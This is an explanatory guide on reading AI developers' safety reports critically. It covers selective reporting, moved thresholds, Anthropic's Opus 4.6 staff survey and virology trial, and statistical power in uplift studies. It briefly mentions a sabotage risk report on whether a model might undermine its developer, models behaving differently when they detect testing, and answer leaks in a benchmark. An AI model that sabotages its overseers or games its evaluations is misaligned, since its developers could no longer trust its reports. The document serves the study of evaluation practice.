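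Singh and colleagues showed that luck of this kind noticeably affects LMArena scores. They submitted two identical copies of a model under different names, and the copies' scores differed by nearly 20 points.

LMArena replied that it had published its policy on testing unreleased models in 2024, and that any developer could submit more of them. It saw no point in listing scores for models the public could not use. It also objected that the paper's simulation treated variants as equally good, when a developer that picks the top-scoring one may simply be picking a better model.

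That last objection makes the problem smaller but doesn't remove it. Suppose the ten variants differ in quality with a standard deviation of 10 points, and luck varies their scores with a standard deviation of another 10. The winner will score about 22 points above the average variant, and about 11 of those points will reflect better quality. The developer has found a better model but overstated how good it is. The developer can fix this by testing the winner again and reporting only the new score. New votes after the model's release will also correct the score over time, but the launch announcement will already have reported the inflated one.

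A developer could make a model look safer in the same way. If ten variants all break the rules in 5% of cases, and the developer tests each in 400 scenarios, the lowest measured rate will be about 3.3% on average. A report that gives a rate of misconduct should state how many variants the developer tested and whether it measured the chosen variant again after selecting it.

### Late and missing system cards

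Sometimes the whole report is missing. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, although it had promised the White House in 2023 to publish a safety report for every major new model. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, asked the company why. On 2 April a spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later the report had still not appeared. Google also did not answer questions about whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model.

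Google later published a 17-page card and described the release as a "preview", with a fuller technical report to follow general availability. Google had advertised the preview as its most capable model, and people who use a preview face the same risks as users of a finished product, so the label was a weaker reason for a shorter report than a limited trial would have been. The launch also left out results that mattered to users, who could not have known from it that the model they had been using since March had reached one of Google's alert levels for hacking.

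Besides Google's case, Nolan and Kahn note that OpenAI published the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks after launch, and that critics found Meta's report on Llama 4 short on detail. A late report is better than none, but it can't help people decide whether to adopt the model when it comes out. A reader should compare the report's date with the model's release date.

Gaps are also common in reports published on time. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders. It scored each from 0 (nothing reported) to 3 (enough detail to understand the result) on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content.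 Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64.

Those two averages are not entirely comparable. Reuel and colleagues found the outside evaluations by searching for work on these subjects, so a paper that covered none of them was unlikely to enter the sample, but a developer's report that left out a subject scored 0 for it. The developers' low average is still informative on its own, since an average below 1 means the typical entry was less than a vague mention.

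The clearest decline was in environmental reporting. The four models released in the third quarter of 2022 averaged 2.25, and the 11 released in the same quarter of 2025 averaged 0.18. Reporting on bias also became less detailed, but recovered in that last quarter. Some of these omissions were a choice, since at least one large company was able to publish environmental figures. In a sample of models, Meta averaged 2.75 on environmental costs, OpenAI 0.29 and Anthropic 0.

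In interviews, ten people involved in developing models explained some of the gaps. One said the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies avoided looking bad by reporting nothing. Another said the company considered bias but downplayed it in the current political climate. Others gave more innocent reasons, such as too few researchers and a lack of good tests for privacy or labor conditions. These ten anonymous interviews show that selective reporting accounts for some of the gaps, but not how common each reason is.

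Outside evaluators can fill only some of the gaps. Anyone with access to a model can test it for bias, but only the developer knows how much energy training took or what it paid the people who labeled the data. Just 8% of developers' reports mentioned those workers' conditions, and outsiders had published almost nothing about them.

A model card may not include safety results, either. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) looked at the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, in January 2026. All but two had a card, but only 75% had a section or field on safety. Many of the safety sections consisted of general warnings, such as that the model might produce harmful content, with no details of how anyone had tested it or when it had failed. More popular models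 did not have fuller documentation. These omissions are serious because people can download and change the models.

### Good reasons to leave a result out

Some results should stay private. A list of the prompts that defeated a model's safeguards would help other attackers, and details of which steps in a weapons project the model does best could guide someone attempting one. The pledge that Google and other companies signed in Seoul in 2024 lets them withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit for society. The companies also agreed to give their governments details that they could not publish.

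A developer can usually withhold the dangerous part and publish the rest. It can name the test, say how many questions it had and state whether the model crossed the threshold, without publishing the questions. It can also show an outside evaluator the full results and let the evaluator say publicly whether those results support the summary. Anthropic did something similar when it redacted much of METR's evidence on AI research but let METR publish its main conclusions. Readers then have to trust METR's judgment, but they don't have to rely only on Anthropic's.

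When a developer says results are too sensitive to publish, a reader can test that reason by checking whether the developer also withholds reassuring results. Suppose Halden published its virology scores for three models while they were low, and now says that such scores are too sensitive. That concern might be valid, because attackers could use a high score to choose which model to break into. But they could infer much the same thing from Halden's sudden silence. Halden could withhold the details and still say that the new model is above its threshold.

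Saturation is another good reason to leave out a test, as long as the developer explains what it means for its claim. A developer that drops a test because the model now passes it also removes evidence that the model might be dangerous. Anthropic avoided this problem with Opus 4.6 by keeping the old scores in its system card and labeling them as saturated. A developer that retires a test should give the last score, explain why the test no longer distinguishes safe models from dangerous ones, and name the test that replaces it. If nothing replaces it, the developer no longer has grounds to rule out the capability.

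Commercial secrecy is a harder reason to assess for leaving out a result, because almost any result might help a competitor. It is more believable when the developer says what kind of information it is protecting and rivals protect it too. It is less believable for energy use, which Meta has reported in detail. Some omissions come from limits on time and money, and a developer can say so. "We did not test this" is more useful than silence, because it rules out the possibility that the developer ran the test and disliked the result.

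The most convincing evidence is a list of tests that the developer publishes before it has any results. The final report can then account for every test on the list. Halden's entry for its fifth test might read: "We ran the virology troubleshooting test in April, and the chatbot scored above the average expert. An outside laboratory has reviewed the questions and answers, but we are withholding them because they describe how to fix failed experiments."

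## Check whether thresholds or answers changed after the results

A developer can publish every test it ran and still change what counts as passing after seeing the results. It might move a threshold, switch to another measure, exclude some data or ask participants to reconsider their answers. Often it has a good reason. But if it looks for reasons to make changes only when it dislikes a result, its results will look reassuring more often than they should.

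Raising a threshold after seeing the results can make a pass much weaker evidence that a model is safe. Suppose developers test 100 dangerous models and 100 harmless ones, and the test flags 80 of the dangerous models and 20 of the harmless ones. Of the 100 models that pass, 20 are dangerous. Now suppose that whenever the test flags a model, its developer reconsiders the threshold, and half the time finds a defensible reason to raise it enough for the model to pass. The test then flags only 40 dangerous models and 10 harmless ones. Of the 150 that pass, 60 are dangerous, so the chance that a passing model is dangerous rises from 20% to 40%.

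Each of those changes could look sensible on its own, but reviewing the threshold only after an unwelcome result weakens the evidence. The problem would be smaller if the developer could reliably tell false alarms from real ones, but readers usually can't check whether it can. The result would be stronger evidence if the developer had fixed the same threshold before the test, even though every number in the report would be identical.

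### Switched outcomes in medical trials

Before a medical trial begins, researchers are supposed to name the outcomes they will measure and pick one or two as primary. Otherwise they could measure twenty things and build the article around whichever improved. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019), a University of Oxford study, examined all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. To check whether researchers had kept to their plans, it compared the outcomes in each article with those in a protocol written before the trial began or, if no such protocol was public, in the trial's registry entry.

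| What COMPare counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Trials with discrepancies that called for a correction | 58 of 67 (87%) |
| Planned primary outcomes correctly reported as primary | 74 of 97 (76%) |
| Planned secondary outcomes correctly reported | 450 of 818 (55%) |
| New outcomes added without a statement that they were new | 365 (5.4 per trial) |

COMPare counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the article declared the change. The 58 trials failed because their articles did not declare changes, many of which may have been reasonable. The COMPare team added two measures to its own study after writing the protocol, and said so in the paper. The study did not assess whether the undeclared changes made treatments look better. An earlier review cited in the paper found that, in the studies that had examined this, outcome switching favored statistically significant results in half of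 the trials.

The team sent the journals a correction letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. *The New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all 31 they received. *The Lancet* printed 16 of its 20, after an average of 150 days. The *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* published all seven of theirs online.

*JAMA* and the *New England Journal* said they lacked space to report every planned outcome, but their articles included 116 new outcomes that the authors had not declared as new. The *New England Journal* also said that interested readers could compare the documents themselves, which took the COMPare team between one and seven hours per trial. Editors at *Annals* objected that first plans can be wrong and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". That is a good reason to let researchers change their plans, but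 COMPare had only asked them to declare the changes.

Some of the journals' replies disputed the facts. The *New England Journal* insisted that one article contained an outcome COMPare had called missing, but its editors had confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment ended. COMPare also acknowledged two errors among the 756 discrepancies it had recorded.

The researchers behind 20 of the trials also replied, and Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analyzed their letters in a companion paper, also titled *COMPare*. Researchers from a blood-pressure trial gave one of the better defenses, saying they had published their analysis plan before they learned which patients had received which treatment. A choice made at that point can't depend on which treatment did better, so it avoids most of the bias. But the researchers should still have declared any changes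 made since the trial began, because a reader who doesn't know about a change can't check when it happened. Goldacre and colleagues also found conflicting sets of "pre-specified" outcomes for this trial in different places.

### The Claude Opus 4.6 staff survey

Anthropic changed its main measure of AI-research ability when its models began scoring too high for the old one to be decisive. Its policy at the time set a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model would cross if it could do the whole job of a junior, remote Anthropic researcher. Anthropic had fixed in advance the scores below which it could easily rule out that a model had crossed this threshold, and Opus 4.6 roughly reached them. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on impressions of how the model handled long, complex tasks and on a survey of 16 technical staff. It set no cutoff for ruling out AI R&D-4 from the survey, and wrote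 only that a model at that level should get "many affirmative responses" from staff across most or all areas of its work.

The survey's 16 respondents judged whether better scaffolding and tools were more than 50% likely to make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job.

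Several of those last five had given other answers that seemed to conflict with their view. For example, some doubted that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help, or estimated that it sped up their own work very little. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It did not report contacting any of the other eleven. Anthropic wrote in the summary of its autonomy results that "0 of 16 participants" believed the model could be made into such a replacement.

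That summary was not quite accurate even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly given a revised answer but "was clearly answering something different". METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) proposed a more accurate version, in which one participant had not directly answered the question and the other 15 put the chance below 50% after follow-up. METR expected Anthropic to make this clear in a revised risk report.

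Anthropic had a sensible reason to follow up, because contradictory answers suggest that people misunderstood the question. But it contacted all five people when only "several" had contradicted themselves, so a yes was apparently enough to prompt a second conversation. A neutral rule would also have covered any of the eleven whose answers conflicted in the other direction, such as someone who said "unlikely" but reported that the model finished week-long tasks in a day.

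METR considered the selective follow-up a minor issue. It thought employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed these five hard, but it had seen only summaries of the exchanges. The commentator Mowshowitz was more suspicious. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, he asked whether the follow-up amounted to reminding people how important it was not to answer yes. Neither he nor METR had evidence that this happened.

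METR was more concerned about the choice of answers. The lowest estimate staff could give was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had seen a 40% chance of the threshold being met within three months, Anthropic would still have recorded 0 of 16. Mowshowitz argued that even a 10% chance should trigger the stricter safeguards, since Anthropic is supposed to rule the capability out rather than find it unlikely. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people enter any percentage.

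The survey's wording may also have steered the answers, because a heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". The survey asked about "modest" improvements in scaffolding, but Anthropic's risk report left out that word, which made the result sound as if it covered larger improvements too.

Anthropic had also changed the sample. Earlier surveys focused on the heaviest users of its models, while this one included staff from general research and infrastructure. Anthropic explained that heavy users may do work that is unusually easy to automate, but conceded that people with less experience of a model may be worse at judging it. The new group's median estimate was that Opus 4.6 raised their productivity by 100%, and Anthropic reported that the group's estimates were lower than those in the earlier surveys. The lower estimates can't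 show that Opus 4.6 helped less than its predecessors, because Anthropic asked different people.

Since Anthropic had not defined "many", it could perhaps have ruled out the threshold even with five yes answers out of 16. The follow-up may therefore have changed how firm the conclusion sounded more than it changed the conclusion itself. Mowshowitz asked how many yes answers would have forced Anthropic to decide the other way, and Anthropic's card does not give a number.

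Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, called the reliance on the survey "crazy" and contrary to the spirit of Anthropic's original policy. Mowshowitz agreed about the spirit of the commitments but thought Anthropic was right to release the model with the safeguards it had. METR also agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from after the release, including its own tests and the lack of credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field of research.

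Anthropic wrote that the case for ruling out the threshold was "more tenuous than for any previous model" and that models in the near future would probably cross it. It also published a sabotage risk report, which examined whether the model might undermine the company's work and what would prevent that. Crossing AI R&D-4 would have required such a report and a level of security that Anthropic already had. Anthropic had promised with the previous model, Opus 4.5, to write these reports for all more capable frontier models, so that it would not have to depend on difficult and subjective judgments. That promise made the survey less important, because Anthropic did much of what crossing the threshold would have required.

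### The arithmetic of one-sided follow-up

Suppose a company asks 100 staff a yes-or-no question. If everyone understood it, 20 would answer yes and 80 would answer no, but 10% of each group misread it and give the opposite answer. Two yes answers become no and eight no answers become yes, so the company records 26 yes answers. If it then finds and corrects every mistake in the answers it checks, the final count depends on whose answers it checks.

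| Answers the company checks | Final count of yes answers |
|---|---|
| None | 26 |
| Only the yes answers | 18 |
| Only the no answers | 28 |
| All of them | 20 |

Checking only the yes answers gives 18, which is closer to the truth than the uncorrected 26, because most staff think no and so most of the mistakes are among the recorded yes answers. One-sided follow-up can therefore improve an estimate and still bias it. Here the bias makes the model look safer, because however carefully the company questions the people recorded as yes, it won't find the two who meant yes but were recorded as no. If a quarter of the 18 people who really meant yes also back down under questioning, the count falls to about 13 or 14.

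In Anthropic's survey, following up with only the five people who had answered yes could lower the count of yes answers but not raise it. If even one of the other eleven had misread the question and meant yes, the correct count would not have been zero. METR's reviewers could examine summaries of the follow-ups, but they could not use them to find a mistake by someone Anthropic did not contact.

### The moved threshold in the virology trial

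Anthropic also changed the threshold in the trial where experts used Opus 4.6 to write virus protocols. In earlier rounds it had registered an average below 4.5 of the 18 possible critical failures (25%) as an important signal of increasing capability. For Opus 4.6 it lowered the figure to 1.8 (10%). Fewer failures mean a more helpful model, so the change made the threshold harder to reach.

Participants using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures. That is well above both the old threshold of 4.5 and the new one of 1.8, so the result was reassuring under either, and the change did not affect the verdict. It could affect a later one. If users of a future model average four failures, that would have been an important signal under the old threshold, but it would be more than twice the new one. Opus 4.5 had already come close to the old threshold, with an average of 5.6.

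Anthropic said it made the change after further analysis and consultation with experts, and that the new figure better represented the problems people face when they physically carry out a complex protocol. This is plausible, since a protocol with four critical errors may fail just as surely as one with eight. But a team that can test its steps in a laboratory may be able to repair four errors more easily than eight, which is a reason to keep the old figure. Anthropic did not date the change, so a reader can't tell whether it came before or after the Opus 4.6 result.

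The two figures also had different purposes. Anthropic had described 4.5 as a signal of growing capability, and it used 1.8 as the threshold for ruling out a dangerous capability. It could have kept both, with 4.5 as an early warning. Google similarly sets alert levels below its capability thresholds.

The time that participants had to write their protocols changed too.

| Model | Days allowed | Average critical failures out of 18 |
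|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 5.6 |

The failures fall as the time limit increases, so the extra days alone might explain the whole pattern. The model, the participants and the time limit changed together, and three averages aren't enough to separate their effects. Anthropic noted that the different time limits might explain some of the differences.

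A developer could also make the same written threshold stricter or looser by changing the time limit. An average of 1.8 failures is harder to reach in two days than in four. Comparing the results with those of people who had no model would be fairer, since both groups in each round had the same number of days.

### How Anthropic revised the research threshold

By April 2026 Anthropic had replaced the research threshold. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview was the first under a new version of its policy, which set the threshold at AI compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic still surveyed its staff, but it also tracked how quickly its models were improving and included examples of the model falling short of its researchers. It found that Mythos Preview had improved faster than the earlier trend, but attributed this to causes other than AI doing the research. It concluded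 that the model did not cross the threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model.

The new threshold is better in one respect, because it could catch AI that greatly speeds up research without replacing every researcher. METR pointed out in its review of the earlier risk report that this could happen, for example if AI ran all the experiments while people chose the direction. The old threshold would miss that case. But the "not crossed" findings in February and April used different thresholds, so together they do not show that the models stayed below the same threshold in both months.

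In August Anthropic published another risk report. It wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the pace had doubled, according to a news item carried by Webull. It had become less confident in that judgment because its most concrete tests were saturating. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

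In February, April and August, Anthropic reached the same verdict on AI research with less and less confidence. A reader should ask how low the confidence would have to fall before the verdict changed. Anthropic reversed the verdict the day after it released Mythos 5.2, but based on what it expected from future models, so the reversal didn't show that the measured speedup had changed.

A developer has less reason to move a threshold if it is willing to act before the evidence is conclusive, as OpenAI was with its computer-using agent and Anthropic was with its early sabotage report.

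### Dates, old results and equal follow-up

A reader should check when the developer set each threshold and when it first saw a result. If the report gives neither date, the developer's report on the previous model may contain the earlier threshold. A change is usually harmless if the developer dated and explained it before testing, but it deserves more suspicion if it first appears next to the result it affects, particularly when it makes the model look safer.

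When a developer changes a threshold or a scoring rule, it should publish the verdict under both versions. Anthropic could have done this for the virology trial in one sentence, by writing that 6.6 failures missed both the old threshold of 4.5 and the new one. It did better with some ordinary capability scores in the same card. A month after publication, an improved check for cheating flagged 11 of the model's answers on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. Anthropic removed the leaks and reran those problems, and eight answers were still correct. The dated entry in its changelog gives the old score (86.81%), the new score (86.57%) and the reason for the change. METR likewise published two versions of its review, one of the risk report as it stood and one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, with an appendix on the differences.

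If a developer goes back to participants, it should contact all of them or choose whom to contact by a rule that doesn't depend on their answers. It should ask everyone the same question in the same words, preferably through someone with no stake in the release, and publish the first answers beside the final ones. Anthropic published the original counts of 11, 3 and 2, which let outsiders find the problem. Contacting the other eleven people would have taken little extra work.

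## Check what the statistics can support

A developer can set its threshold in advance, stick to it and publish every result, but still run a test too small to show which side of the threshold the model is on. Readers can often check this with a calculator if they have the number of tests, the number of failures and, in a trial with people, the size of each group.

### No failures in 300 tests

Suppose Halden sends its chatbot 300 requests for dangerous help and the chatbot refuses them all. The failure rate in the test is zero, but the true rate may be higher. A chatbot that gives in to 1% of such requests would still have about a 5% chance of refusing all 300, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The result rules out rates above 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. When a test finds no failures, a reader can estimate this upper limit by dividing 3 by the number of requests.

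| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures that rate would cause in a million similar requests |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

One failure in 300 would raise the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1.6%, so it matters if Halden drops even one awkward case from the count. Even at a 1% failure rate, an attacker who sends 100 different requests would have a 63% chance of getting at least one answer.

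The shortcut assumes that the tests are independent. If Halden wrote 30 requests and reworded each one ten times, the 300 tests may provide little more evidence than 30 would. In the worst case, where rewording never changes the chatbot's answer, the limit is about 10%. The true limit is between 1% and 10%, and Halden should report both the 300 tests and the 30 original requests.

The limit also applies only to requests like those in the test. Another 3,000 requests of the same kind would not show how the chatbot responds to an attacker who adapts after a refusal, or how it behaves when it doesn't detect that it is being tested.

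Software can understate the uncertainty when a model's results are all the same. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual formula for error bars, which rests on the central limit theorem (CLT), gives a range of zero width when a model gets every question right or every question wrong. For 20 refusals out of 20, the formula puts the failure rate at exactly 0%, while the Wilson interval, an alternative they recommend, runs up to 16%.

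### 21.24 problems out of 45

In one test of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used 45 programming problems that should each take a person more than an hour. To reach the threshold, the model had to solve more than half of them (22.5) on average over ten runs. It averaged 21.24, just short of that, and Anthropic reported that it remained below the threshold.

Whether it did depends on what the 45 problems represent. Anthropic wanted to know whether the model could reliably do most software tasks that would take an entry-level engineer two to eight hours, a far wider class than the test covered. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends treating test questions as a sample from such a class and reporting the standard error, which is roughly how much the score would change with a new sample. For a share p of n independent questions, the standard error is at most √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). Here that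 is √(0.472 × 0.528 ÷ 45), or 7.4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the score, from 33% to 62%. That range includes 50%, so the test can't show that the model would score below 50% on the wider class.

The standard error of 7.4 points would be right if the model always solved some problems and always failed the others. If its chance of solving each problem instead ranged evenly from 0% to 100%, averaging over ten runs would cut the standard error to about 4.7 points, and the interval would be 38% to 56%. More runs would not bring the standard error below 4.3 points, because there are only 45 problems. The model may also tend to solve or fail problems from the same software project together, which would widen the interval again.

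If Anthropic's claim concerned only these 45 problems, only the variation between runs would matter, not the choice of problems. With the same even spread of difficulty, the average of ten runs would typically be off by about 0.9 problems, so the model's shortfall of 1.26 is suggestive at best. If the model nearly always solved or nearly always failed each problem, the same shortfall would be convincing. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the total for each run. The totals would also clear up the average of 21.24, which is impossible for ten whole numbers.

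The result had little practical effect, because Anthropic had already put in place the security this threshold requires. Anthropic treated a near miss more carefully elsewhere in the same system card. Opus 4.6 scored 0.79 on a virology task with a threshold of 0.8, and Anthropic described the model as at the threshold.

A developer that wants to rule out a capability should require the top of the score's confidence interval, rather than the score, to fall below the threshold. With 45 problems and a 50% threshold, this means the model can solve no more than about 16. To rule out the capability with a score as close to the threshold as 47.2%, Anthropic would need around 1,200 independent problems.

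### "No significant difference" in a laboratory trial

Researchers call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. When a trial finds "no significant difference", a reader should ask how large a difference it could have detected. A trial's power is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, which the paper describes as the largest of its kind. Participants had eight weeks to work, without instruction, on tasks that model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the web and leading AI models, with the models' safety classifiers off, and the other 76 to use the web without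 AI. The main outcome was completing three tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data were therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters and with AI multiplying it by more than two and a half, so they don't show that AI gave no help.

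The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and 75 people in each group would have been enough to detect that difference 90% of the time. But the work was much harder than they expected, and so few people succeeded that they calculated the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (a rise from 6.6% to about 12%). A true rise from 5% to 15% would matter a great deal, because it would triple the number of novices who can do this work, but a trial with about 77 people in each group would find it significant only a little over half the time.

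Other results from the trial suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The pooled estimate across tasks was that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one, but it uses far more of the data than a comparison based on nine successes.

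Hong and colleagues conclude that mid-2025 models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex procedures. That conclusion is reasonable if "substantially" means something like a tripling, but the trial can't rule out a doubling. They call the trial underpowered and warn against using it as an estimate of worst-case risk.

Anthropic's creative-biology trial of Opus 4.6 had only 20 participants. Those with the model scored about twice as high as those without it, but Anthropic gives no confidence interval for that doubling in the text, and with so few people the interval could be very wide. Suppose each group had ten people, the average scores were 40 with the model and 20 without it, and the standard deviation in each group was 20. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would then run from about 1 point to 39, or from almost no help to nearly a tripling.

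Anthropic also reported no significant difference between people who used Opus 4.6 and people who had used Opus 4.5. With ten people in each group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.3 standard deviations, which is a very large effect. It would detect a difference of half a standard deviation less than one time in five. The comparison is therefore almost no evidence that Opus 4.6 is no more helpful than Opus 4.5.

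### Fifty comparisons in OpenAI's GPT-4 study

An early dispute over a safety trial was about how many comparisons the developer had made. In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), 50 biology PhDs and 50 students answered questions about five stages of making a biological weapon, from choosing an agent to releasing it. Everyone could use the internet, and half of each group could also use GPT-4. The PhDs' version of GPT-4 did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the ordinary version. Graders scored the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4.

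With GPT-4, the PhDs' average accuracy was 0.88 points higher on a 10-point scale, and the students' was 0.25 points higher. OpenAI reported that neither difference was statistically significant and summarized the finding as "at most a mild uplift". It added in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy.

The conclusion depended on a correction for multiple comparisons. OpenAI tested five measures (accuracy, completeness, innovation, time and difficulty) on five tasks in two groups of people, which makes 50 tests. If GPT-4 had no effect and the tests were independent, there would be a 92% chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% significance threshold. OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides that threshold by the number of tests. For 50 tests, a result would count as significant only if chance would produce one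 that extreme at most 0.1% of the time.

That protection greatly reduces statistical power. Suppose GPT-4 raised scores on one task by 0.8 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider a large effect. With 25 people in each group, a single one-sided test would detect it 87% of the time at the 5% level, but only 33% of the time at the 0.1% level.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, objected that the correction is meant for researchers who try many comparisons without a clear hypothesis. OpenAI had one obvious question, whether GPT-4 made people more accurate, and he thought a single test of total accuracy should have answered it. Walsh (2024) described this in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* as the core objection to the study, and also noted that the same differences could have been significant with many more participants.

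Marcus was right about the main question, but some of his other evidence was weaker. He argued that the PhDs with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks in one of OpenAI's analyses, which would happen only 1 time in 32 with coin flips. But the same people did all five tasks, so a group that happened to have stronger biologists could lead on every one. He also highlighted a task on which four of 25 PhDs with GPT-4 reached a high score, versus one of 25 without it. Chance would produce a gap at least that large in GPT-4's favor about 17% of the time, and he picked the task after seeing the results.

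OpenAI has a fair defense. A company that runs 50 tests without correcting for their number can find something alarming or reassuring in almost any data. OpenAI also disclosed the result that didn't suit its headline, and wrote that GPT-4 "may increase experts' ability" to find information about biological threats. It had kept the study small partly to limit how many people learned about making weapons, and it acknowledged that the study could detect only very large effects. OpenAI itself made the critics' strongest point, that standard statistical methods guard against false alarms, while in a safety test a missed danger may do far more harm.

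The phrase "at most a mild uplift" is harder to defend, because "at most" refers to the top of the confidence interval. If the PhDs' scores had a standard deviation of 1.8 points in each group, the 95% interval for the 0.88-point rise would run from about −0.1 to 1.9. OpenAI would have had to argue that even a rise of 1.9 points was mild, but it wrote that nobody yet knew how much extra information would be dangerous. It could have avoided most of the dispute by naming total accuracy as its main outcome before the study and treating the other tests as exploratory.

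### State the largest tolerable effect

An inconclusive safety trial can help an AI developer, because many readers will take "no significant difference" to mean "no danger". If the trial is read that way, the developer is more likely to get a reassuring result when it recruits fewer people, makes more comparisons and corrects for them more strictly. An inconclusive trial hurts a drug company, by contrast, because the company has to show that its drug works.

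An equivalence test reverses this incentive. Before the trial, the developer states the largest effect it would tolerate, called the margin. Afterwards, it may claim safety only if the whole confidence interval lies below the margin. A small trial produces a wide interval, so it will usually fail the test. When only one direction matters, as here, statisticians call this a non-inferiority test.

Halden's restated claim was that its chatbot would raise novices' success rate by at most five percentage points. If Halden had obtained exactly the results of Hong and colleagues, its chatbot's users would have done slightly worse than the others. But by a standard method for small counts, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 10 points lower with AI to 7 points higher. Halden could not support its claim with these results, because the interval includes increases of more than five points.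 If 6% of people succeed and the chatbot truly makes no difference, Halden would need about 350 people in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out an increase of more than five points.

Halden would pass with the original 153 people if the margin were ten points. But from a base of 6.6%, a ten-point rise would mean two and a half times as many successes. Choosing the margin is therefore a judgment about harm, and a developer should defend its choice before seeing the data. Readers can't assess the margin unless the developer discloses it. METR (2025) reports that when asked about its biology tests, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" but did not share them or the reasoning for them.

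A developer can also check that its test can detect a problem. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adapts a method with fixed equivalence margins. The method compares a model with itself, where it should find no difference, and includes changes with a known effect, which it should detect. If a test misses a known change, its failure to find an unknown one is very little evidence that the model hasn't changed.

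### Error bars for model evaluations

Most results in a system card are scores on sets of questions, and the number of questions can give a false impression of precision. The math test MGSM, for example, has 250 problems, each in ten languages. A model that can't solve a problem in English will often fail it in Thai too, so the 2,500 questions contain much less information than 2,500 separate problems would. Miller calculated the standard error for Anthropic models with and without grouping related questions. Grouping made it 1.9 times as large on MGSM, so the 2,500 questions were worth only about 700 independent ones. Grouping made it three times as large on a reading test with several questions about each passage.

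A careless comparison of two models can have the opposite problem and make the uncertainty look too large. Suppose Halden's old chatbot refuses 400 of 500 disguised requests for dangerous help, and the new one refuses 385 of the same 500. If Halden treats the two scores as unrelated, the 95% interval for the change runs from about 2 points better to 8 points worse, and it can report that the change is not significant. But suppose the two chatbots differed on only 35 requests, with the old one refusing 25 of them and the new one refusing the other 10. Comparing the chatbots request by request, as Miller recommends, removes the variation in difficulty that affects both scores. The interval then runs from 0.7 to 5.3 points worse, so the new chatbot is probably less safe than the old one.

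Miller's formulas need many questions. Bowyer and colleagues tested the usual intervals on simulated data where they knew the true score. With 100 questions, a supposed 95% interval contained that score only 92.5% of the time. The intervals did worse with fewer questions, and grouping related questions did not solve the problem in small tests. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. Many tests of dangerous skills are that small, because questions that require experts are expensive to write.

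More recent work suggests that published error bars are often too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. If so, an interval labeled "95%" would contain the true value only about 57 to 76% of the time. Another concern, summed up in the title of *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026), is that a hundred problems from two sources may reveal less than fifty problems from twenty.

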